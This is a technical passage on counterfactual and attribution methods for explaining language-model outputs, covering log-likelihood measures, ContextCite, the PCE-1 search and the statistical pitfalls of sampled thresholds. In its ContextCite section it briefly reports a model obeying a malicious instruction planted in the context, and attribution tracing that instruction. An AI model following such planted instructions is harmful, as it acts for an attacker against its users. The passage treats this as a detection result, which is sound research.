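The total change in a response's log-likelihood doesn't show how the change is distributed across tokens. A drop of 2 nats, which makes the response 7.4 times less likely, can come from twenty tokens that each lose 0.1 nats or from one token that loses 2. The twenty small losses may reflect a slight change of tone across a whole paragraph, while the single large loss may fall on the word "not". A fixed threshold is also easier to pass when responses are long. A 400-token letter that loses 0.005 nats per token also drops by 2 nats, and even a trivial edit to the prompt can usually cause that.

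Dividing by the number of tokens makes responses of different lengths comparable. It does not separate the two cases above, because if both responses have twenty tokens, both lose 0.1 per token. It can also hide a decisive change in one token. If "not" loses 2 nats in a 400-token letter and no other token changes, the average falls by 0.005. The same threshold on the average also allows very different changes in total probability at different lengths. A fall of 0.1 per token makes a 10-token answer less likely by a factor of 2.7 and a 400-token letter less likely by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

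*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) provides some evidence of how much averaging over tokens weakens the signal. It studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. To find out whether an answer came from the passages, the researchers replaced a value in them, typically a date, with a false one and asked again. A model that repeated the original date had relied on its memory. They then tested whether token probabilities could identify these cases without the second question, by comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages. Measured at the disputed token, the comparison ranked a memory-based claim above a passage-based one 79 percent of the time, averaged over six models. Guessing would give 50 percent. The figure fell to 67 percent with the likelihood of the whole sentence, which had about a dozen tokens, only one of them carrying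 the date.

Abbas and colleagues chose the disputed token, so they knew which one to score. When they scored every number in the answer instead, the figure for one model fell from 76 to 67 percent. A letter of reference may have no single disputed token, in which case it makes sense to keep the shift at every token. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) go further by comparing the full next-token distributions at each position of a fixed response, which also shows what other words were likely there. They gave two models accounts of ethical disputes, with and without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered one model's accuracy from 76.2 to 72.6 percent. A search of 500 of that model's responses found only four that clearly acknowledged the suggestion, so reading the responses would have missed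 an influence that appears in the distributions.

Another remedy is to score the response against a named alternative $y^\circ$. The log-odds are $\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y^\circ \mid x)$, and a substitution shifts them by

$$\Delta(y) - \Delta(y^\circ).$$

Measuring the change in log-odds between the response and an alternative extends contrastive saliency from single tokens to whole responses. Any effect that the substitution has equally on both responses cancels out. For example, if deleting a word leaves a broken sentence and makes every sensible reply 3 nats less likely, the log-odds do not change. A longer alternative starts with a lower log-likelihood, but it does so under both prompts, so the difference cancels too. The drawback is that someone has to choose the alternative.

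### The same answer in different words

Suppose the model answers the earlier question about raw kidney beans with "No, they contain a toxin." Adding "Explain it to a five-year-old" to the prompt changes the reply to "No, they would give you a bad tummy ache." The answer is the same, but the log-likelihood of the original wording falls from −4 to −12 (all figures in this example are invented). The original wording is now almost 3,000 times less likely, so the addition passes any reasonable threshold on the fixed-response measure, even though it explains nothing about why the model said no.

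Log-odds can fix this if the alternative is well chosen. "Yes, they contain no toxin" is as ill-suited to a five-year-old as the original, and its log-probability might fall from −10 to −18. The log-odds are then 6 under both prompts, so the shift is zero, which is correct. But if the alternative were "Yes, they are yummy", its log-probability might rise from −16 to −11. The log-odds would then drop from 12 to −1, as if the answer had reversed, although the model's answer is still no. The alternative has to give a different answer from the original in the same style.

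One could also score only the word "No", whose probability the addition barely affects. This works whenever the first token determines the answer. It also avoids a problem with the sum, which includes later tokens that are conditioned on the original "No". If an edit made "yes" the more likely answer, the probability would fall mostly at the first token. Once "No" is in place, "they contain a toxin" may be as likely as before, and a per-token average would spread the one large fall over the whole reply.

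Maria's letter has neither a deciding token nor an obvious opposite. An enormous number of other letters would have praised her in much the same way, and we can infer little about their probabilities from the probability of this one. The fixed-response measure is therefore best suited to short answers with few possible wordings, or to cases where the exact wording matters, such as a quotation. Some researchers supplement it. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports the fall in the original response's average log-likelihood when the most influential pieces of context are removed. It also has the model write a new response without those pieces and compares the two responses using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

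### Finding the context that matters

Researchers had used changes in the likelihood of fixed text to explain language models before anyone called the results counterfactual explanations. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, asked which earlier words a model needs in order to predict the next one. Their best rationale for a token $y_t$ is the smallest set $S$ of earlier tokens from which the model would still predict it:

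$$\min_S |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_{w} P(w \mid y_S) = y_t$$

A rationale is a part of the input that is enough to keep the prediction, whereas a counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that is enough to alter it. If two sentences in an article both give the date of a treaty, either one is enough as a rationale for the date, but removing the date from the answer requires deleting both.

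Finding the smallest set is intractable in general, so Vafa and colleagues build a set greedily. They start with no words, repeatedly add the word that most raises the probability of the target, and stop when the target becomes the top prediction. In their illustration, the target is "bark" and the set so far contains only "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, adding "hungry" gives 0.13, and adding "The" or "and" gives 0.04 or less, so they add "loud".

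GPT-2 handled such incomplete text badly. When it saw only the word "the", anywhere other than at the start, its top prediction was another "the". Vafa and colleagues fixed this by fine-tuning it on texts with randomly missing words, which didn't harm its predictions on complete texts. Strictly speaking, the rationales then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original. Vafa and colleagues tested the method on prompts such as one that mentions landing in Japan, has an aside about a dream, and then calls for the name of the capital. Greedy rationales averaged 7.1 tokens, compared with 14.5 for the best alternative based on attention weights or gradients, and 43 percent of them included nothing from the aside, compared with at most 13 percent for the other methods. On 40 examples where an exhaustive search was feasible, the greedy rationales were about 1.2 times as long as the shortest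 possible.

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) measure how sentences of context affect whole statements, rather than how words affect single tokens. They hold a statement from the response fixed, along with everything the model wrote before it, and measure how far its log-probability falls when they remove parts of the context. They call a sentence relevant if removing it changes the statement's probability by a factor of at least 2 (0.69 nats). Even in long contexts, few sentences usually met this threshold.

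Removing each sentence in turn takes one run of the model per sentence. ContextCite removes random subsets of sentences instead, and fits a linear formula that uses which sentences are present to predict the log-odds of the model generating the statement. (For an improbable statement, these are almost equal to its log-probability.) The fitting procedure pushes most sentences' weights to zero, so a few dozen runs are enough. In an example about Antarctic weather, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, and two sentences accounted for most of the effect. When the model had obeyed a malicious instruction planted in the context, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time. However, a linear formula adds up the effects of separate sentences, so it cannot properly represent the treaty article, where either sentence alone is enough.

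Later work has mostly tried to make such measurements with less computation or to apply them elsewhere. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are needed to approximate the effect of removing each passage in turn, and its guarantee depends on the model being stable. *Tokengeist* (2026) uses ContextCite to trace influences through long conversations with AI agents, which takes 64 runs per call. Attention weights need one run, and on one benchmark they did better than ContextCite for two of four models and worse for the other two.

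*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) points out that a passage can support an answer and still score near zero, meaning that removing it barely lowers the answer's likelihood, because the model already knew the fact. The paper compares how four methods ranked the same context before and after the model had learned the relevant material. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the overlap between the rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues regard this as unfaithful, and would judge a passage by whether the model can answer correctly with and without it. A near-zero score is still right for a counterfactual explanation, because removing the passage would not have changed the output, but it doesn't show whether the passage supports the answer.

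The other critique is harder to dismiss. In the experiment with false dates, Abbas and colleagues also removed passages one at a time and recorded the fall in likelihood. This identified memory-based claims only 61 percent of the time on average, and ContextCite, which they ran on one model, did no better than chance. They suggest that deleting a passage lowers support for every possible date at once, whereas replacing the date forces a choice between two. Redundant passages weaken the signal further. Their own measure is also limited, because it mostly detects whether the model could already produce the date without the passages. One model could do so in 220 cases, but in 191 of them it still followed the altered passage, which only the substitution itself revealed.

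### Who can see the probabilities

All these measures need the probability that the model assigns to text supplied by the user. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can get this probability, but some software doesn't return it by default. On one widely used server program, the operator has to turn on probabilities for prompt tokens separately from those for generated tokens, according to the forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*.

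Commercial interfaces give much less. In July 2025, Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini, covering each chosen token and its leading alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). When a developer asked on Google's forum why newer models lacked them, the reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Anthropic's guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probabilities field as always empty.

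OpenAI's support for log-probabilities varies by model. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users obtained log-probabilities for generated tokens from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, although requests for several alternatives often failed. Other models in the series return an error saying that reasoning models do not support the feature. Users can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the same rule holds, the last two return no log-probabilities.

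Some interfaces to closed models return token probabilities, but only for text the model generates, not for a response the user chooses. When the user changes the prompt, the model writes a new reply, and the interface returns the probabilities for that reply. One-word answers are an exception. If "Yes" and "No" both appear among the leading alternatives for the first token, the user can compare their log-odds across prompts. For longer answers, users have to generate many responses to each prompt and compare how often a property appears.

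## Setting a threshold when outputs are sampled

Prompt-counterfactual explanations, which Goethals and colleagues first tried out in a workshop paper, *What If the Prompt Were Different?* (Goethals, Sedoc and Provost, 2025), rely on repeated sampling. A classifier scores every response, and an aggregate, such as the average score or the share of responses with the property, turns the scores into one number, $\hat f$. For a prompt $x$ and a set $S$ of its words or sentences, write $x_{\setminus S}$ for the prompt with those elements masked. With a threshold $\tau$, the set $S$ explains the output if

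$$\hat f(x) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \hat f(x_{\setminus S}) < \tau,$$

and no smaller set within $S$ has the same effect. In the example of the horrible short story about a dog, the aggregate is the average sentiment of 100 stories, the threshold is zero, and $S$ contains only the word "horrible". (There the signs are reversed, because the average has to rise.)

This threshold is a level the output must cross, whereas δ was the size of a shift. A prompt whose output starts far above the level therefore needs a larger shift than one whose output starts just above it.

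### The PCE-1 algorithm

PCE-1, the search procedure from Goethals and colleagues, needs a generator, a classifier, a prompt, an aggregate and a threshold.

1. Generate a fixed number of responses to the original prompt and compute the aggregate. If it does not exceed the threshold, stop, since there is nothing to explain.
2. Replace one element of the prompt with underscores, generate the same number of new responses, and record the aggregate. Do this for every element in turn.
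3. Sort the elements by these results. Each element whose masking brought the aggregate below the threshold is an explanation by itself.
4. Form larger sets from the remaining elements and test them, smaller sets first and, within each size, those with the most promising scores first. Whenever a set works, discard every larger set that contains it.
5. Stop after five explanations or 60 seconds.

Steps 1 and 2 resemble an earlier method from *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs* (2024), which masks each word of a system prompt, generates several outputs, and averages the change in a score. That method produces an importance score for each word, and PCE-1 adds the threshold and the search over sets.

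Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote ten news articles from one of the test prompts, the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". A classifier labelled eight of them right-leaning. Masking each of the headline's ten words in turn required another 100 articles. Only masking "RFK" brought the count below five, to three. The other nine words form 36 pairs, and the search found that masking one of these pairs, "accusation" and "after", also left three. With OLMo 2 1B, a smaller model, the headline again gave eight right-leaning articles, but masking any one of five words brought the count below five, so the search never reached the pairs. Masking "Trump" left no right-leaning articles, and masking "to" left one.

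### Headlines, rare toxicity and stories

Goethals and colleagues ran PCE-1 on both models in three case studies. In the study of political leaning, the prompts were headlines and the models wrote the articles. The classifier received only the article and labelled it left, centre or right. The researchers kept headlines that mostly led to right-leaning articles, a direction they say they chose arbitrarily.

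The toxicity study needed a different threshold because toxic responses are rare. The study sampled 100 responses to each of the first 1,000 prompts in a public collection, and most prompts never produced a toxic response. For OLMo, the overall rate was 0.6 percent. Ten responses per prompt would be too few, since a prompt with a true rate of 6 percent yields no toxic response in ten attempts more than half the time. The study therefore also sampled 100 responses for each masked version and set the threshold at 5 toxic responses in 100.

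In the sentiment study, the elements were whole sentences because the prompts were long. The aggregate was the average negativity of ten stories, and the threshold was zero.

| Case study | Model | Responses per version | Threshold | Explanations per prompt | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | Llama | 10 | 5 in 10 | 3.06 | 1.12 words |
| Political leaning | OLMo | 10 | 5 in 10 | 4.77 | 1.04 words |
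| Toxicity | Llama | 100 | 5 in 100 | 5.00 | 1.08 words |
| Toxicity | OLMo | 100 | 5 in 100 | 4.43 | 1.15 words |
| Sentiment | Llama | 10 | average of 0 | 2.47 | 2.16 sentences |
| Sentiment | OLMo | 10 | average of 0 | 2.40 | 2.22 sentences |

Not all of the explanations are intuitive. For a prompt about the death penalty, masking the instruction "Finish the following story." reduced Llama's negativity from 1.00 to 0.00. For a few headlines that produced ten right-leaning articles out of ten, the search found no explanation for Llama. This can mean that the model leans the same way regardless of the headline, which Goethals and colleagues regard as informative in itself, but it can also mean that the search reached its 60-second limit.

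### New headlines and synonyms

To find out whether the explanations say anything about other prompts, Goethals and colleagues listed the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines. They then went to 21,382 headlines that they had not yet analysed and picked the 100 with the most of these words. OLMo's articles from these headlines were right-leaning 49.8 percent of the time, against 38.3 percent for 100 random headlines (p = 0.008). Each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points. (The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but the p-value fits only if they are standard errors.)

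The words therefore predict something about new headlines. But the list includes names such as "Netanyahu" and "Trump", and headlines with those names cover different events from random headlines, so the difference may come from the topic. A second comparison keeps the topic the same by taking these headlines and replacing the 20 words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit" and "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu". The right-leaning share fell from 49.8 to 31.4 percent.

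This is the better evidence that wording matters, but it lacks a control in which other words in the same headlines are replaced. The sentiment study did have such a control, and it made a large difference. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the improvement came from rewording anything at all. (The comparison is a little unfair to the explanations, because in 31.6 percent of cases the random sentence was also in one.)

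### Crossing the threshold by chance

All these explanations rest on counts from samples, and a count can fall below the threshold by luck. Suppose that a headline gives right-leaning articles 60 percent of the time and that masking a certain word changes nothing. The chance that fewer than five of ten new articles lean right is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.6^k \, 0.4^{10-k} \approx 0.17.$$

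PCE-1 would then report the word as an explanation. In a twelve-word headline where no word has any effect, the chance of at least one such report is $1 - 0.83^{12}$, or about 89 percent.

The published results use a looser threshold than the algorithm as written. The algorithm requires fewer than five right-leaning articles in ten, but the results list "told" as an explanation for the headline "Biden told Bibi U.S. won't support an Israeli counterattack on Iran", where masking the word left exactly five. The table gives the chance of a spurious explanation under both thresholds.

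| True rate | Responses | Rule | One idle word passes | At least one of twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | below 5 | 17% | 89% |
| 60% | 10 | 5 or below | 37% | over 99% |
| 80% | 10 | below 5 | 0.6% | 7% |
| 80% | 10 | 5 or below | 3% | 33% |
| 6% | 100 | below 5 | 28% | 98% |
| 6% | 100 | 5 or below | 44% | over 99% |

The danger is greatest for prompts whose true rate is close to the threshold. When the rate is far from the threshold, chance is a poor explanation. If the RFK headline has a true rate of 80 percent with OLMo, ten articles with none leaning right would occur by chance about once in ten million attempts. Masking "Trump" did change the articles, but masking "to" had nearly as large an effect. On average, only 38 percent of OLMo's articles for a random headline lean right, so any edit that makes a headline more like an average one will tend to bring its right-leaning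 share below 5 in 10.

Chance can also make the search miss a real explanation. If masking a word lowers the true rate of right-leaning articles to 40 percent, five or more of the ten sampled articles will still lean right 37 percent of the time, and the word will fail the test. The search may then pair it with a word that has no effect and report both. The pair looks irreducible because each word failed alone, but the useful word would have passed with other samples.

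### Selection makes it worse

A search picks the best of many results, so the result it reports tends to overstate the effect, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose the true rate is 60 percent and twelve words, each tested with ten samples, have no effect. The lowest of the twelve counts would still average about 3.5 out of 10, and a reader who saw only that count would think the word had a sizeable effect.

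Rankings of language models have the same problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half, and scored them again on the other. The top-ranked model's score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average. Their correction, which estimates the overstatement by repeatedly resampling the tasks, reduced the error to 0.73 points.

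Filtering has a similar effect even without a ranking. In an example from *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a change makes a system worse, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation equal to the size of the true effect. The measurement is right on average, but someone who accepts the change only when it appears to help will overestimate its effect by an average of about 1.5 times the true effect's size.

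In the case studies, Goethals and colleagues selected prompts for their high observed scores before the search began. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 toxicity prompts have a true rate of 3 percent. About 16 of them will produce six or more toxic responses in 100 and appear to exceed the threshold. Because their true rate is already below it, masking any word appears to work 82 percent of the time. As written, PCE-1 scores the original prompt again before it starts, which would eliminate most of these prompts, but about 8 percent of them would still pass.

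Llama's results fit this pattern but don't prove it. Every toxicity prompt reached the limit of five explanations. One prompt, "This is the Tinker Bell school of foreign policy that", gave six toxic responses in 100, and masking "is", "the", "of", "Bell" or "foreign" gave none. If the true rate were 6 percent, masking a word that had no effect would give no toxic responses only 0.2 percent of the time, so chance would not plausibly explain all five zeros. Either the prompt's true rate was well below 6 percent or masking almost any word suppressed toxic continuations, and "of" would not explain the toxicity in either case.

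### More responses, and fresh ones

The simplest remedy is to sample more responses. With 100 articles per version instead of ten, an idle word in a headline with a true rate of 60 percent passes only 1.7 percent of the time, and a twelve-word headline yields a spurious explanation 18 percent of the time instead of 89 percent. With 200 articles, the chance of a spurious explanation for the headline falls to about 2 percent. Rare properties require far more responses. When the true rate is 6 percent and the threshold is 5 percent, reducing the chance that one idle word passes from 28 percent to 1 percent takes about 3,000 responses for each masked prompt.

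An interval around each count would at least show how uncertain it is. The familiar formula, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unsuitable for small samples. If none of ten responses has the property, the estimated standard error is zero and so is the width of the interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that such 95 percent intervals contained the truth only 92.5 percent of the time even with 100 observations. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ responses, with $z = 1.96$, is

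$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right).$$

The 95 percent Wilson interval for the true rate is 0 to 28 percent when none of ten sampled articles is right-leaning, and 11 to 60 percent when three are. Masking "RFK" left three right-leaning articles, so the true rate could still be above the threshold.

Testing many words requires a stricter standard for each. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so with twelve words a 5 percent error rate becomes about 0.4 percent per word. Under this standard, a word is accepted only if a count that low or lower would have at most a 0.4 percent chance of occurring at a true rate of exactly 50 percent. The count must therefore be zero with ten articles, or 36 or fewer with 100. This correction covers only the words tested singly, and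 testing the pairs and larger sets in step 4 would raise the number of tests considerably.

Searching with few responses and then confirming with new ones often takes fewer responses overall. An idle word that passed on ten articles at a true rate of 60 percent has a 1.7 percent chance of passing again on 100 new ones. Across twelve words, the chance that any spurious explanation survives both rounds is about 3 percent, and only the words that passed the first round need the extra articles. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) similarly advises researchers choosing among prompts to report the winner's accuracy on data not used to choose it. The second round is needed anyway to check validity, which means running the changed input through the model again.

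### Comparing whole distributions

One can also test whether an edit changed the responses at all, instead of counting one property. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, proposed a method that needs only the responses and a model that converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

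Suppose we have ten letters for Maria the nurse and ten for Maria the surgeon. The nurse letters form 45 pairs, and the similarities within these pairs show how much the letters vary when the prompt stays the same. Pairing each nurse letter with each surgeon letter gives another 100 pairs. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of similarities as the effect size. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

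Two batches from the same prompt will differ a little, so the effect size has to be compared with differences that arise by chance. A permutation test estimates these by repeatedly shuffling all 20 letters, dividing them into two new groups of ten, and recomputing the divergence. If the occupation made no difference, the original divergence should be typical of the shuffled ones. If 9 of 999 shuffles give a divergence at least as large as the original, the p-value is $(1+9)/(1+999) = 0.01$.

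The 2024 version of the test wrongly treated the similarities as interchangeable, even though each response takes part in many pairs. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) corrected this in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* by shuffling the responses. For testing several edits, they also recommend the Bonferroni correction, with more responses to compensate for the stricter standard. By their formula, going from one test to twelve requires about 75 percent more responses per prompt at the usual settings (5 percent false alarms and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect).

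They tried it on a healthcare question preceded by an instruction to act in some role. With GPT-4, the answers changed significantly for "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer", but not for "child", "robot from the future" or any of the four medical roles. With Llama 3.1 8B, they changed significantly for three of the non-medical roles and none of the medical ones. With Gemma-2-9B, they changed significantly for three medical roles and no others. The experiment made 72 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, so three or four of the 18 significant results could be false positives.

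A significant result from a permutation test on response embeddings shows that an edit changed the meaning of the responses. It doesn't show whether the rate of a particular property, such as rudeness, rose or fell, or whether it crossed a threshold, so it isn't enough for a counterfactual explanation. The rate can also cross a threshold while the embeddings hardly change, because a rude and a polite answer to the same question share most of their content. Auditors can use the test to screen edits, but they still have to count how many responses have the property.

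### Significant but trivial

With enough responses, almost any edit to a prompt produces a statistically significant difference. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama model 168,700 times whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and as many times about "R.A. Fisher". The share of "Yes" was 87.0 percent for one spelling and 94.8 percent for the other. The difference is real, but people would not accept the full stops as a reason for the answer.

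Acharyya and colleagues therefore compare an edited prompt with a set of prompts that the user considers equivalent to the original. They estimate the rate for each prompt and measure the distance from the edited prompt's rate to the nearest rate in the set. The edit counts as a change only if that distance exceeds a margin. Both the margin and the set need to be chosen carefully. The more equivalent prompts the set includes, the more likely it is that one of them has a rate close to the edited prompt's by chance, which would hide a real change. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a related test that compares versions of a model. Users can adjust its tolerance so that small changes in toxicity do not raise an alarm.

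In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how much such a baseline matters. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of them. When they instead paraphrased a single sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1 percent. They then repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical triage, comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changed about as many tokens, because longer paraphrases change more answers. Only five of 120 tests remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, all for exclamations and other colourful language given to the smaller of two models.

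In that study, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model had effects larger than the model's variation on an unchanged prompt, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. More samples alone would therefore not have helped. The procedure can still find real effects. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in biographies from male to female, the log-odds that a model would choose "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 0.5. Because a paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning, the baseline can be too strict, and an edit that fails the comparison may still matter.

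PCE-1 has no baseline of this kind. Masking "to" in the RFK headline satisfies the definition of an explanation if the drop is real, but if masking or rewording most other words has the same effect, "to" has no special importance. Comparing the effect of masking each word with the typical effect in the same prompt would reveal this, using numbers that step 2 already produces.

### Mean, median or tail

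The statistics also depend on the aggregate, and so does the meaning of the explanation. Suppose that a classifier rates the negativity of ten dog stories from 0 to 1, that the threshold is 0.5, and that four edits to the prompt produce these results (invented figures):

| Edit | Scores of the ten stories | Mean | Median | Mean of the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | eight at 0.9, two at 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
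| A | three at 1.0, seven at 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | four at 1.0, six at 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| C | six at 0.6, four at 0 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | ten at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Edits A, C and D count as explanations when judged by the mean, A, B and D when judged by the median, and only D when judged by the average of the worst two scores. The mean is appropriate when the total over many stories matters. The median describes a typical story, and requiring it to be below 0.5 is nearly the same as requiring fewer than half the stories to score above 0.5, as in the political study. An edit can pass either test even if a few stories get the worst possible score. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise objects to training a model on its average score, because good outputs can offset toxic ones.

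Two measures from finance describe the tail of the scores. The value at risk at the 95 percent level is the score that only the worst 5 percent of cases exceed, and the conditional value at risk is the average score within that 5 percent. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms, compares models mainly by the conditional value at risk because it reflects how severe the worst cases are and not just where they begin. A prompt-counterfactual explanation based on the tail would identify which words must be removed for even the worst responses to become acceptable.

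A tail threshold requires many responses, since the worst 5 percent of 100 responses is only five. Goethals and colleagues suggest "practically never toxic" as a goal, which also requires many. To be 95 percent confident that a prompt's rate of toxic responses is below 1 percent, one needs about 300 responses with no toxic ones. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) gives upper bounds on both tail measures that hold, with high probability, for all the candidate prompts at once. A search that accepted a masked prompt only when its bound was below the threshold would account for both sampling error and the number of candidates.

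Such bounds take the classifier's scores as given. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) used one version of a toxicity classifier in place of human judges and a fine-tuned version as the automated scorer. On responses from Llama 2 7B, the version replacing the judges gave more very high scores than the automated scorer did. An explanation based on the automated scorer's highest scores could therefore certify a masked prompt whose worst responses human judges would still reject.

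## Fragments, their replacements and measures of similarity

Besides a threshold for how far the output must move, a counterfactual search requires a list of fragments that it may replace, a source of replacements, and a distance for ranking the changed prompts. All of these affect which explanation the search returns.

### Token, word, phrase or sentence

The size of the fragments can change which edit a search returns. An example is the earlier request for a letter about "Maria, a nurse who comforts dying patients", with the same five edits and invented figures and a threshold of 0.30. If the fragments are words, the closest edit that works is still the two-word change to "vaccinates healthy patients". If they are phrases, replacing "who comforts dying patients" with "who vaccinates healthy patients", "who runs clinical trials" or "with ten years' experience" changes only one fragment.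 These three edits therefore tie, although they change two, three and four words, and a search that breaks ties by the size of the shift returns "who runs clinical trials". The coarser explanation is also vaguer. It shows that something in the clause matters, and it counts as irreducible even if some of the replaced words made no difference.

Tokens are often smaller than words. If the software splits "vaccinates" into two tokens and keeps "comforts" whole, a search that swaps single tokens can't replace one word with the other, and some of its swaps produce non-words. Tokens are a more natural choice for programs, where changing one symbol can change what the program does. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) looks for the fewest tokens whose replacement changes a model's prediction about a program, and uses a model trained to fill gaps to generate plausible replacements.

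At the other extreme, a fragment can be a whole sentence, but Maria's request is only one sentence long. Replacing it would change the output enough to pass any threshold, because the model would no longer be writing about Maria, but it would explain nothing. Sentences are useful fragments when the prompt contains many of them, as in the story prompts that Goethals and colleagues masked sentence by sentence. Larger fragments also leave fewer combinations to search.

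Replacing fragments of a prompt can't reveal the effect of text that the prompt lacks. *CoCoGEC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alters the context around grammatical errors to produce training data for models that correct grammar, rather than to explain their outputs. It replaces error-free phrases within the sentence and adds error-free sentences before and after it. In a preliminary test, GPT-4's corrections got worse when the researchers randomly altered words, and worse still when they combined the sentence with others.

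### Deleting, masking, filling in and rewording

Once a fragment is chosen, there are four common ways to change it:

| Operation | Result for "a nurse who comforts dying patients" |
|---|---|
| Deletion | a nurse who dying patients |
| Masking | a nurse who ____ dying patients |
| Infilling | a nurse who treats dying patients |
| Paraphrase | a nurse who consoles people at the end of their lives |

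The usual objection to deletion and masking is that they produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, which may itself change the output. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared several replacements on text classifiers, using the loss of accuracy as a sign of how much the altered inputs differed from the training data. It mainly recommended training the model on such inputs beforehand, much as Vafa and colleagues did with GPT-2. For models without this training, it recommended replacing the word with a mask token or blocking the model's attention to it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) describes blocking attention as setting the attention weights of removed tokens to zero.

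The classifiers in that comparison included BERT, which learned by filling in mask tokens and has therefore seen millions of them. Autoregressive models lack this exposure because they learn to predict the next token, and researchers disagree about whether that matters. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) masks words in prompts to large language models, on the view that this removes a word's meaning without making the input unnatural. *ICE* (2026) avoids masks for autoregressive models because masks lead to degenerate outputs. It deletes tokens instead, and also replaces tokens with ones from other examples.

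In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how often removing tokens from film-review sentences made the sentences out of distribution. They removed the tokens that various attribution methods ranked as important, and counted an altered sentence as out of distribution if it was more improbable than 99 percent of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2b, masking produced such sentences at least 93 percent of the time, and deletion between 20 and 81 percent, depending on the attribution method. With three infillers they had trained to write natural replacements, the figure was between 1 and 11 percent. For a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the reviews, however, no replacement method produced them more than 2.3 percent of the time. The objection that altered sentences are out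 of distribution is therefore strong for general-purpose models, the ones most people want to explain, and weak for at least some models tuned to a single task.

A mask can also fail to hide what it covers. *RORA* (2024) gives the example of English negation, which attaches to an auxiliary verb. In "She did ____ go", the gap almost certainly contains "not", and the model can infer this as easily as a reader can.

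Infilling avoids broken sentences, but the infilling model's biases influence which explanations a search can find. Natural text also does not always give better results. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) re-examined a method that scores a word by replacing it with BERT's suggestions and averaging the change in a classifier's output, and found no evidence that it was better than deleting the word. The earlier evidence for the method came from a test that also replaced words with BERT's suggestions. When the test deleted words instead, deletion did better.

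Pham and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The first is that deleting a single word hardly reduces a classifier's accuracy. The second is that predictable words score near zero, which also affects Shilpika and colleagues' score. In "a good stepping stone", for example, BERT puts "stepping" back with a probability of 0.98. Filling gaps with BERT did help when about half the words were missing, at least on tests that retrain the classifier, but it did not bring the results closer to human judgements of which words matter.

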